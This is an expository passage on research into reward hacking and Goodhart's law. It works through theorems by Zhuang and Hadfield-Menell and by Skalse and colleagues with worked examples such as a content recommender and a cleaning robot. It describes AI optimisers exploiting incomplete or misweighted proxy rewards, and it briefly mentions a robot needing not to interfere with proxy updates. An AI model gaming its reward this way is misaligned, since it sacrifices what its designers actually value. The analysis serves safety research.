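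This gave them a different starting point from the taxonomy's. Manheim and Garrabrant begin with a statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal, and that relationship then collapses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic model consists of a list of things the designer values, a limit on how much of them the world can hold at once, and a proxy that includes only some of them. It has no sample, noise or correlation, so there is no error for the optimiser to select and regressional Goodhart can't occur. The harm comes from trade-offs, and the conditions that make it severe are familiar from economics, such as diminishing marginal utility (each further unit of something is worth less than the last).

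One of their remedies lets the designer revise the proxy at regular intervals as the world changes, much as the parties to an incomplete contract might renegotiate it.

Gao and colleagues later linked Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting to the taxonomy. Under their heading for extremal Goodhart, they remark that a reward model that ignores relevant features resembles this setting, because in both cases the proxy fails to depend on something that matters. Garrabrant gave a different reason for the category, which was that extreme values lead to unfamiliar situations. A proxy can also leave something out in familiar situations. The resemblance is closest when the omission does little harm at first and a lot later.

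### When two rewards order policies alike

Skalse and colleagues started from research on when two reward functions amount to the same thing. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard result on potential-based shaping, the kind of extra reward that gains nothing from going round in a loop. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ as follows:

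R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential of the starting state is 0, every policy keeps exactly the return it had before.

For example, in the two-state race, let the potential of Course be 0 and the potential of Lagoon be 10, with γ at 0.9 as before. Crossing into the lagoon now earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points. Staying there costs 1 point per step, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and crossing back costs 10. The circling boat gains 9 points on its first step and loses a discounted total of 9 over the rest of the run, so its proxy return is still 36. The shuttling boat gains 5.26 × 9 and loses 4.74 × 10, which cancel out apart from rounding. The racing boat never leaves the course, so its rewards stay the same. Some individual rewards have changed, but every policy has the same return as before, so the order of the policies is the same too.

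Earlier researchers therefore treated two rewards as equivalent if they put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues loosened this requirement to get their definition. Two policies can tie under one reward and not under the other, but the two rewards must never put them in strictly opposite orders. They present this as one way of saying that a proxy is "aligned enough".

Their proofs also use shaping. If many different rewards give every policy the same return, occupancies can't vary freely in every direction, because otherwise some policy would get different returns from two of those rewards. In the race, each policy has four occupancies, which must add up to 10. The total for the lagoon must also equal 0.9 times the sum of the occupancies for crossing from the course and staying in the lagoon. These two equations leave two dimensions in which occupancies can vary. In general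 there are |S|(|A| − 1) such dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

Skalse and colleagues also related their definition to earlier work on reward functions. Abel and co-authors showed in 2021 that some orderings of policies can't come from the usual kind of reward function, in which the reward depends only on the current step. Leike and co-authors showed in 2018 that for any single desired behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal, but they didn't ask how that function would rank everything else. Skalse and colleagues' definition needs the whole ranking because it compares every pair of policies. In 2017, Everitt and co-authors described decision processes in which the agent sees a corrupted reward instead of the real one. Skalse and colleagues call these two rewards exactly analogous to their own proxy and true rewards.

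Karwowski and colleagues, including last author Joar Skalse, work in the same tradition. They measure the distance between two rewards as an angle, which is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order. They use the geometry of linear programming to explain why the true return can start to fall, and they cite papers from 1981 and 1989 for the method of steepest ascent.

The taxonomy could hardly have supplied any of this. Its paper doesn't include policies, and comparing two reward functions over a whole set of policies is different from asking why one measurement diverged from another.

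### Examples, experiments and one another

The formal papers took their examples from published collections. Victoria Krakovna, the first author of DeepMind's post on specification gaming, maintains a spreadsheet of cases. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, mention that it has dozens of entries and give the example of a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. The papers led by Skalse, Gao, Karwowski and Laidlaw all cite the spreadsheet or the DeepMind post, mainly to show that the problem is real and common.

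Experiments gave the formal papers something more precise to build on. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt built faulty proxies by hand for several simulated environments. Skalse and colleagues report that optimising these proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, and call the study the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on reward hacking. They cite plots from this study and an earlier one on Atari games, in which the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

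Laidlaw and colleagues used environments from the same study to test a definition. One simulates traffic in which a few self-driving cars influence a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. They checked that the two rewards were correlated under ordinary driving and that the correlation broke down once an agent optimised speed. They ran similar checks on pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model. A failed check would count against their definition, so the examples do more than illustrate it.

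Laidlaw and colleagues also built on the existing practice of penalising a language model for drifting too far from its starting point during training. They sought a theoretical justification for this practice and ended up recommending a different penalty. To estimate it, they adapted a technique from imitation learning in which a second network learns to tell the trained agent's behaviour from the original's.

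Marklund and colleagues use information theory to ask how many bits a designer would have to communicate about the true reward before a proxy built from the message was safe to optimise. They argue that the number is impractically large. A designer who only chooses between pairs of outcomes picked by someone else can convey at most one bit per choice.

The researchers also respond to one another's work. Skalse and colleagues object that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on diminishing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost, and offer results for arbitrary MDPs. Laidlaw and colleagues find Skalse and colleagues' condition on proxies too restrictive to be realistic. They also reject an assumption from research on robust decision-making, that the proxy differs from the true reward by at most a fixed amount, because in realistic cases the difference can be arbitrarily large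 in some states. Marklund and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among works describing how reward hacking might become catastrophic, but say it is unclear whether such scenarios would be easy to avoid.

In explaining why the field needed a new definition, neither Skalse and colleagues nor Laidlaw and colleagues say that the taxonomy's four categories are wrong, that they overlap, or that someone tried to formalise them and failed. An author building on the taxonomy, or trying to replace it, would probably have discussed at least one of these points.

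### What a citation can show

Deleting every reference to Manheim and Garrabrant would not change any definition, theorem or experiment in the papers by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Skalse and colleagues, Karwowski and colleagues, or Laidlaw and colleagues. The paper by Gao and colleagues would lose a page of interpretation but keep its results. This is good evidence that the formal papers didn't use the taxonomy, but it is harder to tell whether the taxonomy influenced them.

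The taxonomy may have influenced the questions the formal papers asked, even if it doesn't appear in their results. Joar Skalse, first author of the 2022 paper on hackable rewards and last author of the one on Goodhart's law, had earlier written a paper with Scott Garrabrant and three others. Gao and colleagues cite that 2019 paper under adversarial Goodhart. Skalse therefore probably knew the taxonomy as more than a reference to cite, but working with Garrabrant on another subject doesn't show that he drew on the four categories.

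The acknowledgements are weak evidence that the taxonomy did not influence the formal papers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Gao and colleagues, and Laidlaw and colleagues all thank people for advice or discussion, but none of them names Manheim or Garrabrant.

Similar conclusions don't show that a formal paper drew on the taxonomy, because both can have a common source. Garrabrant recommended quantilization as a remedy for extremal Goodhart, and Skalse and colleagues list it among alternatives to ordinary reward maximisation. But they cite Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers for it, so they could have learned of it without Garrabrant.

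The categories could also have reached the formal papers indirectly. Thomas and Uminsky summarise all four, with their subcategories, and both Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and Skalse and colleagues cite their paper. However, they cite it for the harm that metrics do and for criticism of metrics in general. Thomas and Uminsky drop the categories after the summary and arrange their cases under their own headings. In one case, about waiting-time targets in English emergency departments, official figures had 90 percent of patients seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of surveyed patients said they had been. Thomas and Uminsky put this case under the heading that people will game metrics. Manheim and Garrabrant would presumably call it adversarial Goodhart, which means much the same.

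Citations can also be wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite OpenAI's post about the boat race for methods that limit an agent's impact on the world, but the post is not about that. The reference next to it in their list is a well-known survey of safety problems, so they probably cited the wrong number. A citation count would still record the post as a source for their discussion of impact.

Papers that cite the same source do not always connect it to the same category. Gao and colleagues describe a 2019 study of overfitting by Xingyou Song and co-authors as closely related to causal Goodhart. Karwowski and colleagues cite the study for faulty inferences from correlations in the environment, which is nearly the same description, but they do not mention the category.

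Better evidence would have to come from early drafts, exchanges with referees, or the authors' own accounts of how they arrived at their definitions. A referee's request can add a citation to the related work without changing the rest of the paper, and an author who tries the four categories and gives up on them may leave no trace of it in the final text. At least one person, Krakovna, worked on both the examples and the categories. Her collections supplied many of the cases, and in August 2019 she and Ramana Kumar published a blog post, *Classifying Specification Problems as Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which Gao and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues both cite.

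## What does it cost to leave part of the objective out?

People who write an objective for an AI system usually leave out some of what they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin with the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because he forgot about food. They then identify conditions under which such an omission must lead to a bad outcome, whatever method the optimiser uses.

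### A world with a budget

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute a person cares about. The person's utility U(s) serves as the true reward, although it scores states rather than steps. U was the proxy in Garrabrant's notation, but here it is the goal. Utility rises whenever any attribute rises. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up more of a shared budget. Each attribute i has a floor b_i.

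A robot acts on a proxy utility, Ũ, that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those J. The robot changes the state continuously, stays within the budget, and eventually pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how it changes the state.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

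The paper describes the starting point only as having high diversity and well-being. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3, diversity and well-being start at 6, and nothing can fall below 0. Suppose too that the proxy is revenue plus engagement, and that the robot uses up the spare budget before it reduces the omitted attributes.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
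|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| Omitted attributes at their floor | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot can make its first gain without reducing any attribute, because the squares add up to only 90 at the start. After that, it has to reduce diversity and well-being, but utility keeps rising for a while. Because the budget counts squares, cutting an attribute from 6 to 5 frees more of the budget than raising another from 4 to 5 uses. Once all four attributes reach 5, each further exchange lowers utility.

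Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same kind of rise and fall, and find that every choice of two attributes eventually loses utility. With these invented numbers, a proxy that weights any two attributes equally ends at a utility of 14.1. A proxy with one attribute ends at 10, and one with three ends at about 17.3, all below the starting value of 18. But if the system had started with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two attributes at 2, for a utility of 6, all these proxies would have left the designers better off. In this example, an incomplete proxy always misses the best state, but whether it makes things worse depends on where the system starts.

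### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 concerns the state in which the robot ends up. If the state converges to some point s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k

Every attribute the proxy leaves out falls to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed budget to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy value, so it would not have finished. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and note that the end state may not even be bad. For instance, if diversity and well-being could never fall below 5, the robot would stop with all four attributes at 5, which is the best possible state.

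Theorem 2 concerns how bad the end state can get. Optimisation is "u-costly" if driving the proxy to its highest value always takes true utility to u or lower in the limit. (If the proxy only keeps returning towards its highest value, without settling there, utility need only keep returning to u or lower.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two conditions are equivalent:

1. The set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every number u.
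2. For every u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

A compact set includes its edges and doesn't extend to infinity. The first condition therefore means, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The second means that any incomplete proxy can cause unlimited damage, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

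Compactness guarantees that, among the acceptable states (the possible states with utility of at least u), one has the highest proxy value. If an omitted attribute is above its floor in that state, the robot can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy value above that of every acceptable state. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum will therefore leave the acceptable states permanently, whatever route or optimisation method it uses.

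Without compactness, the robot may be able to raise the proxy forever without lowering utility. Suppose there are only two attributes, utility is their sum, and their sum may not exceed 10. If the proxy tracks only the first attribute, the robot can keep raising that attribute and lowering the second by the same amount, and utility stays at 10. The states with a utility of 10 stretch to infinity, so none of them has the highest proxy value.

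Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that their content example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. The example shows utility declining, but it can't show an unlimited loss. The model requires C to rise with every attribute, and C doesn't do so below 0 because the square of a negative number is positive. Pushing diversity below 0 would therefore use up budget instead of freeing it, so the robot would have no reason to do it. Utility stops falling at 14.1, however low the floors are.

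Another invented budget removes this problem. Utility is again the sum of four attributes, but the constraint is now e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄ ≤ 4. If all four attributes start at 0, they use up the budget exactly, and utility is 0, the highest value the budget allows. The robot then maximises the sum of the first two attributes.

| Floor for the omitted attributes | Final proxy utility | Final true utility |
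|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | −1.0 |
| −5 | 1.380 | −8.6 |
| −10 | 1.386 | −18.6 |
| −100 | 1.386 | −198.6 |

The proxy can never exceed 2 ln 2 (about 1.386), so the robot soon has almost nothing left to gain. When the floor drops from −5 to −10, the proxy rises by less than 0.01 and the person loses about 10. The robot still makes this trade because the proxy doesn't include the person's loss.

To describe which worlds behave like this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

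(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. In the content example it is 1/(2sᵢ), which falls as the attribute grows only because further units cost more. Sensitivity can also fall because further units are worth less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the compactness condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity tends to 0 without ever rising as the attribute grows, U and C are each sums of separate terms for the attributes, and the cost of a further unit never drops below some positive amount. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The exponential budget breaks the last condition, since a unit costs almost nothing when an attribute is very low, but the acceptable states still form a compact set.

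### Holding things fixed, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. For both, they keep the compactness condition and also assume that U and C are smooth, that U is concave (roughly, marginal returns never increase) and that C is convex (marginal costs never decrease).

One remedy is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. The designer builds the proxy by fixing the omitted attributes at their current values in the true utility function. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. In the content example, the robot stops at 19.5, when it has used up the spare budget, and never reaches the best state, at 20. It is hard to build a robot that avoids disturbing a large set of things nobody has listed. Existing research tries to do this by limiting how much the robot changes the world overall, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect robust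 versions to remain hard to build.

The other remedy is to let the person check the state at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot can behave in any way that raises the proxy. Such a robot could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the person checked, so the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

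Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient. It never moves to a state if another possible state has at least as high a proxy value, requires less change to some attribute, and requires no more change to any other. The robot may still reduce diversity to increase revenue, but it can't reduce diversity needlessly.

Under this assumption they prove Theorem 3. Let s⁽⁰⁾ be the current state, and let the proxy mention the J attributes whose sensitivities are strictly the largest there, with the others filled in at their current values. Then there is a neighbourhood of s⁽⁰⁾ in which every efficiently reachable state that improves the proxy also improves utility:

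if Ũ(s) > Ũ(s⁽⁰⁾), then U(s) > U(s⁽⁰⁾)

At the start of the content example, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/6, and diversity and well-being each have 1/12. The designers are therefore right to put revenue and engagement in the proxy at first, but they keep them there too long. If the robot moves slowly enough between checks, the designers can choose the pair again at each check, with a guaranteed improvement each time until the sensitivities are equal. In this example, the sensitivities become equal at the best state, but in other cases they may do so elsewhere. A designer who can include only one attribute in the proxy has no guarantee even at the start, because revenue and engagement are tied for the highest sensitivity.

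Combining the remedies does reach the best state. At each step, the designer lets the robot trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and holds all the others fixed. The robot must be able to leave attributes alone, and the designer must be able to keep changing its proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each is hard to achieve and note that the robot must also not interfere with the updates.

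Changing the proxy also requires a lot of knowledge. To choose the most sensitive attributes, the designer has to know how much each one currently matters, including those that never appear in the proxy. The method therefore suits a designer who knows every attribute but can only put some of them into code. It helps less if they left out well-being because they couldn't measure it, and it doesn't help if they never thought of it.

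### How much depends on the budget?

The harm in this model arises because the attributes compete for a shared budget. If each of the four attributes had a separate limit, the robot could maximise revenue without reducing diversity. It would have no reason to protect diversity, but it would gain nothing by destroying it. The model excludes this case by assuming that raising any attribute brings the state closer to the same limit.

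Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018 preprint, published 2019) that designers shouldn't rely on completing the objective, because misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem and not merely the result of poor engineering. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, people treat their community's view that an action is wrong as a reason against it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will have to do the same.

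Including every attribute in a proxy may not be enough, because the proxy could still be simpler than the true utility function. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful and suggests that this causes problems for applying decision theory. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) reports that Neth found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but thought it considered too few kinds of proxy.

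Cross and colleagues study proxies that include every attribute but may trade them off wrongly. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimising it always brings expected true utility to η or lower in the limit. The Pareto frontier is the set of possible states where raising any attribute requires lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when this frontier contains a point with utility of η or less. In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant using a proxy that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the agent might still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

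Including every attribute in the proxy helps only if the weights are roughly right. In the content example, a proxy that gives revenue a weight of 10 and each of the other attributes a weight of 1 ends with revenue at about 9.85 and the others at about 0.99. True utility is then 12.8, lower than the 14.1 that results from leaving out diversity and well-being.

These results are weaker than Theorem 2 in one respect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every incomplete proxy does harm in their kind of world, while Cross and colleagues show only that at least one proxy that passes a test is harmful. They also find that a badly weighted proxy can lead to the worst state only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape. This can't happen in the content example, because the worst state has all four attributes at 0, and a proxy that values all of them would always lead away from it.

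Catastrophe is also possible without a shared budget. In another of Cross and colleagues' models, the world has no attributes and no budget, and the designers can only check that the proxy is close to the true utility function in nearly all states. However strict the check, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst state, because it can have a very narrow spike there. The number 1000 in Garrabrant's sampling example plays the same role as this spike. Cross and colleagues concede that such a proxy isn't particularly natural and that they haven't shown training is likely to produce one.

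Marklund and colleagues also do without a budget. Their claim that a safe proxy needs too many bits of information about the true reward rests on a lower bound:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is a capable agent's highest chance, averaged over possible environments, of reaching any single outcome. D measures the gap between the required performance and the performance an agent would get from optimising an arbitrary objective. If p is one in a million, the required performance is 0.5 and the arbitrary objective yields 0.001, then D is about 4 bits and the designer must supply about 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for realistic cases, since a single outcome might take terabytes to describe.

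Their proof replaces the budget with another strong assumption, that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They relax it only by allowing outcomes within a known group to share a value. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, and a designer could use the regularity to convey more about them with fewer bits. So neither paper shows that incomplete objectives are catastrophic in general, only that they are under certain further assumptions about the world.

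Marklund and colleagues do reach a similar conclusion about remedies. They prove that, under a mild condition, for any amount of information the designer can supply, some proxy combined with sufficiently limited optimisation beats the best that an uninformed agent could do. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Limited optimisation also works in the content example, where stopping the robot when all four attributes reach 5 gives the best possible result, but in both cases the hard part is knowing when to stop.

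### Is this extremal Goodhart?

The proxy in this model has no noise, so the harm isn't regressional Goodhart. The harm isn't adversarial Goodhart either, because the robot's only goal is the proxy it was given and there is no second party to exploit that proxy.

Causal Goodhart doesn't fit either, because each extra unit of revenue adds a unit of utility. The harm also remains under Garrabrant's test, which is to select states instead of changing them. Searching a huge sample of possible states for the highest revenue plus engagement would turn up one with almost no diversity or well-being.

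There is a much stronger case for classifying the content example as extremal Goodhart. Utility rises and then falls as the proxy grows, and the limit on the sum of squares is a four-dimensional version of Garrabrant's circle. Manheim and Garrabrant's subtype of model insufficiency fits even better, because the omitted factors, diversity and well-being, come to dominate.

But the harm can occur without extreme values. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 6 and the other two at 3.74, which uses up the budget and gives a utility of 19.5. From there, every possible state with a higher proxy value has a lower utility, however small the increase. In the exponential example, utility also falls from the beginning. The proxy doesn't work within a familiar range and then fail past some threshold. The same utility function and budget apply everywhere, and the designer might know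 both exactly.

Competition for resources is therefore better treated as a separate mechanism, which the taxonomy did not name. It produces extremal Goodhart when the starting point leaves room for an initial gain, and an immediate loss when it doesn't. Garrabrant came close to naming it in his adversarial category, where the adversary's goal and the true goal need the same resources. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the attributes in the proxy compete with the omitted ones for resources without an adversary.

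The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Cross and colleagues, like Garrabrant, recommend quantilization to limit optimisation. If the system starts with revenue and engagement at 6, milder optimisation of the same proxy reduces the loss but can't produce a gain. Switching to a proxy that includes diversity and well-being can produce one, because those attributes now have the highest sensitivity.

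## When is a proxy reward unhackable?

Skalse and colleagues do not assume the shared budget that causes the losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and they consider any two reward functions in any finite MDP. They want to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy, but they start with the simpler question of when optimising it could make things worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" treats optimisation as any search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy returns. It doesn't assume that the agent reaches the best policy, because training in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and often stops short of it. It also assumes nothing about which policies the agent passes through during training. The agent could therefore move from any policy to any other with a higher proxy return, so a proxy is unhackable only if no such move lowers the true return.

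### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie never counts as a conflict. The definition therefore permits the boat's move from shuttling to circling, which raises the proxy return but leaves the true return unchanged.

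Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Two rewards can never conflict if they are equivalent, meaning they put all the policies in Π in the same order, or if either is trivial, meaning it gives every policy in Π the same return. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

One might hope to find them by simplifying the true reward. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if, for all policies π and π′ in Π,

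- J₁(π) < J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′), and
- J₁(π) = J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) = J₂(π′),

and at least one pair of policies ties under R₂ but not under R₁. A simplification can merge policies that the true reward separates, but it can't separate policies that the true reward ties. Skalse and colleagues compare this with quantilization, which in effect treats the best few percent of policies as equally good. A simplification can also merge policies in the middle or at the bottom.

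### The cleaning robot

The main example is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean from the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward function assigns one number to each room, listed in that order, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1].

| Rooms cleaned | True return | Return under [1, 1, 0] | Return under [1, 0, 0] |
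|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable if the robot's choices are deterministic. To increase its proxy return, the robot has to clean at least one more of the two rooms the proxy rewards. The most true reward it can lose by doing so is 1, for leaving the kitchen dirty, so the true return never falls.

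This guarantee is limited because the definition only covers policy changes that raise the proxy return. A robot that cleans all three rooms can stop cleaning the kitchen without losing any proxy return, which leaves the owner worse off by 1.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is also not a simplification of the true reward [1, 1, 1], because cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen have the same true reward but different proxy rewards. The proxy would be a simplification if the owner valued the attic and bedroom at 2 each and the kitchen at 1.

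A proxy can also count every room equally when the true reward does not. With a true reward of [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable, since any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest as an intuition that a proxy can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any one detail it keeps. They found no simple rule that covers every case, even with three rooms, and conclude that one has to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

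### What a coin toss changes

The previously unhackable proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable once the robot can randomise. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well. Its expected return is 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. Cleaning only the attic returns 1 under both. Switching from the coin toss to cleaning only the attic therefore doubles the proxy return but lowers the true return.

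Cleaning only the attic and cleaning both the attic and the kitchen tie under the proxy, with a return of 1 each, but their true returns are 1 and 2. If the robot following the second plan occasionally skips the attic, its proxy return drops just below 1 while its true return stays close to 2, so the two rewards now rank the plans in opposite order. Unless the proxy is trivial, a little randomising can turn any tie of this kind into a conflict, so the two rewards can avoid conflicts only if they have exactly the same ties.

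Skalse and colleagues give a related argument for policies that can remember the past. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. An agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of these two policies to follow throughout, and varying the weight gives a scale of mixtures from worst to best. Under each reward, any other policy is exactly as good as some mixture on that scale. If the two rewards place the policy at different points, a mixture halfway between those points is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other.

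For example, cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1, a third of the way from cleaning nothing to cleaning all three rooms. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], its return is 0, the same as cleaning nothing. The halfway mixture cleans all three rooms one time in six and nothing otherwise, so its true return is 0.5 and its proxy return is 0.33. It is therefore worse than cleaning only the kitchen under the true reward but better under the proxy.

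This argument works for the robot because the robot makes only one choice, but it doesn't work in general for stationary policies, which look only at the current state. In a hallway, an agent that picks left or right at the start and sticks to it behaves differently from one that picks again at every step, and a stationary policy can only pick again at every step.

### Theorem 1

Skalse and colleagues reach the same result for stationary policies by another route. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, which is a region where every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the region. If two rewards are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set, they are equivalent on it. The set of all stationary policies qualifies, since it includes the open region of policies that give every action some positive probability. The theorem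 places no further conditions on how the environment works. (The paper's abstract puts it more loosely, as if one of the two rewards had to be constant.)

The proof begins by replacing action probabilities with occupancies, because expected return is linear in them. In an open region, every policy takes every action with positive probability and so reaches every state. One can then recover the policy from its occupancies:

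π(a | s) = η(s, a) / Σ η(s, a′), summing over all actions a′

Because the conversion is continuous and invertible, it maps an open region of policies to an open region of occupancies with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. A small enough step from any point in this region, in any direction within those dimensions, still gives the occupancies of some policy.

All the points with the same true return as one such point form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The points with the same proxy return form another. If the two hyperplanes tilt differently, they cut the space around the point into wedges. In one wedge, the true return is higher and the proxy return is lower than at the original point. Because the region is open, some policy lies in that wedge, so the rewards are hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, the two hyperplanes must therefore coincide.

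Linearity then extends the result from this small region to the whole set. Two policies tie exactly when the difference between their occupancies is parallel to the hyperplane. Since both rewards have the same hyperplane, they have the same ties everywhere. An unhackable pair of rewards with the same ties puts all policies in the same order.

The robot's probabilities of cleaning each of the three rooms can serve as occupancies. Suppose it cleans each room half the time. Lowering the attic's probability by 0.1 and raising the kitchen's by 0.2 increases the true return by 0.1 but decreases the return under [1, 1, 0] by 0.1. The only non-trivial proxies that never conflict with [1, 1, 1] in this way are its positive multiples, such as [2, 2, 2].

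The result depends on linearity. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a forum post about the paper, Joar Skalse compares tanh, which rises everywhere, with ReLU, which is 0 for negative inputs and then rises. The two functions never put two numbers in opposite orders, even though ReLU gives all negative numbers the same value. A linear function can't behave like ReLU, because if it is flat along a direction in one place, it is flat along that direction everywhere.

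*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives Theorem 1 without assuming that returns are linear in occupancies. At any policy, either some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the two conflict, or the two returns always rise together. The paper proves that in the second case the two policy orderings agree everywhere. The argument also covers agents that have the right reward but plan with a wrong model of the environment.

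### Only the good policies

Theorem 1 also applies to the set of policies whose return is within some ε of the best possible, for any ε above 0, because this set contains an open subset. Skalse and colleagues consider this set to address the objection that conflicts among bad policies don't matter because a competent learning algorithm will never produce those policies.

For example, the highest possible return under the proxy [1, 1, 0] is 2. Consider only policies that score at least 1.9 under this proxy. One always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen, and its return is 2 under both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the attic and kitchen and cleans the bedroom 95 percent of the time. Its return is 1.95 under the proxy and 2.95 under the true reward.

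They also consider nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability of at least δ, where δ is below 1. If δ is 0.9, the robot may always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times in ten. This policy has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9, while cleaning only the attic has a return of 1 on both. Skalse adds in the post that the theorem covers the set of policies sufficiently close to a given base policy.

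### Finite sets of policies

The deterministic policies of a finite MDP form a finite set, which contains no open subset. For finite policy sets, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that every reward function has a non-trivial counterpart that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it.

The proof finds the partner by gradually changing R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every strict ranking by the end. With finitely many policies, there must be a first point at which some strict ranking becomes a tie, and no ranking has reversed by then. The reward function at that point is the partner, provided the path avoids functions that tie everything. For example, if the true reward is [2, 2, 1], the path can start by lowering the kitchen's value. The order of the eight choices doesn't change until that value reaches 0, where cleaning the kitchen stops making a difference.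 The partner is therefore [2, 2, 0], which orders the choices the same way as [1, 1, 0].

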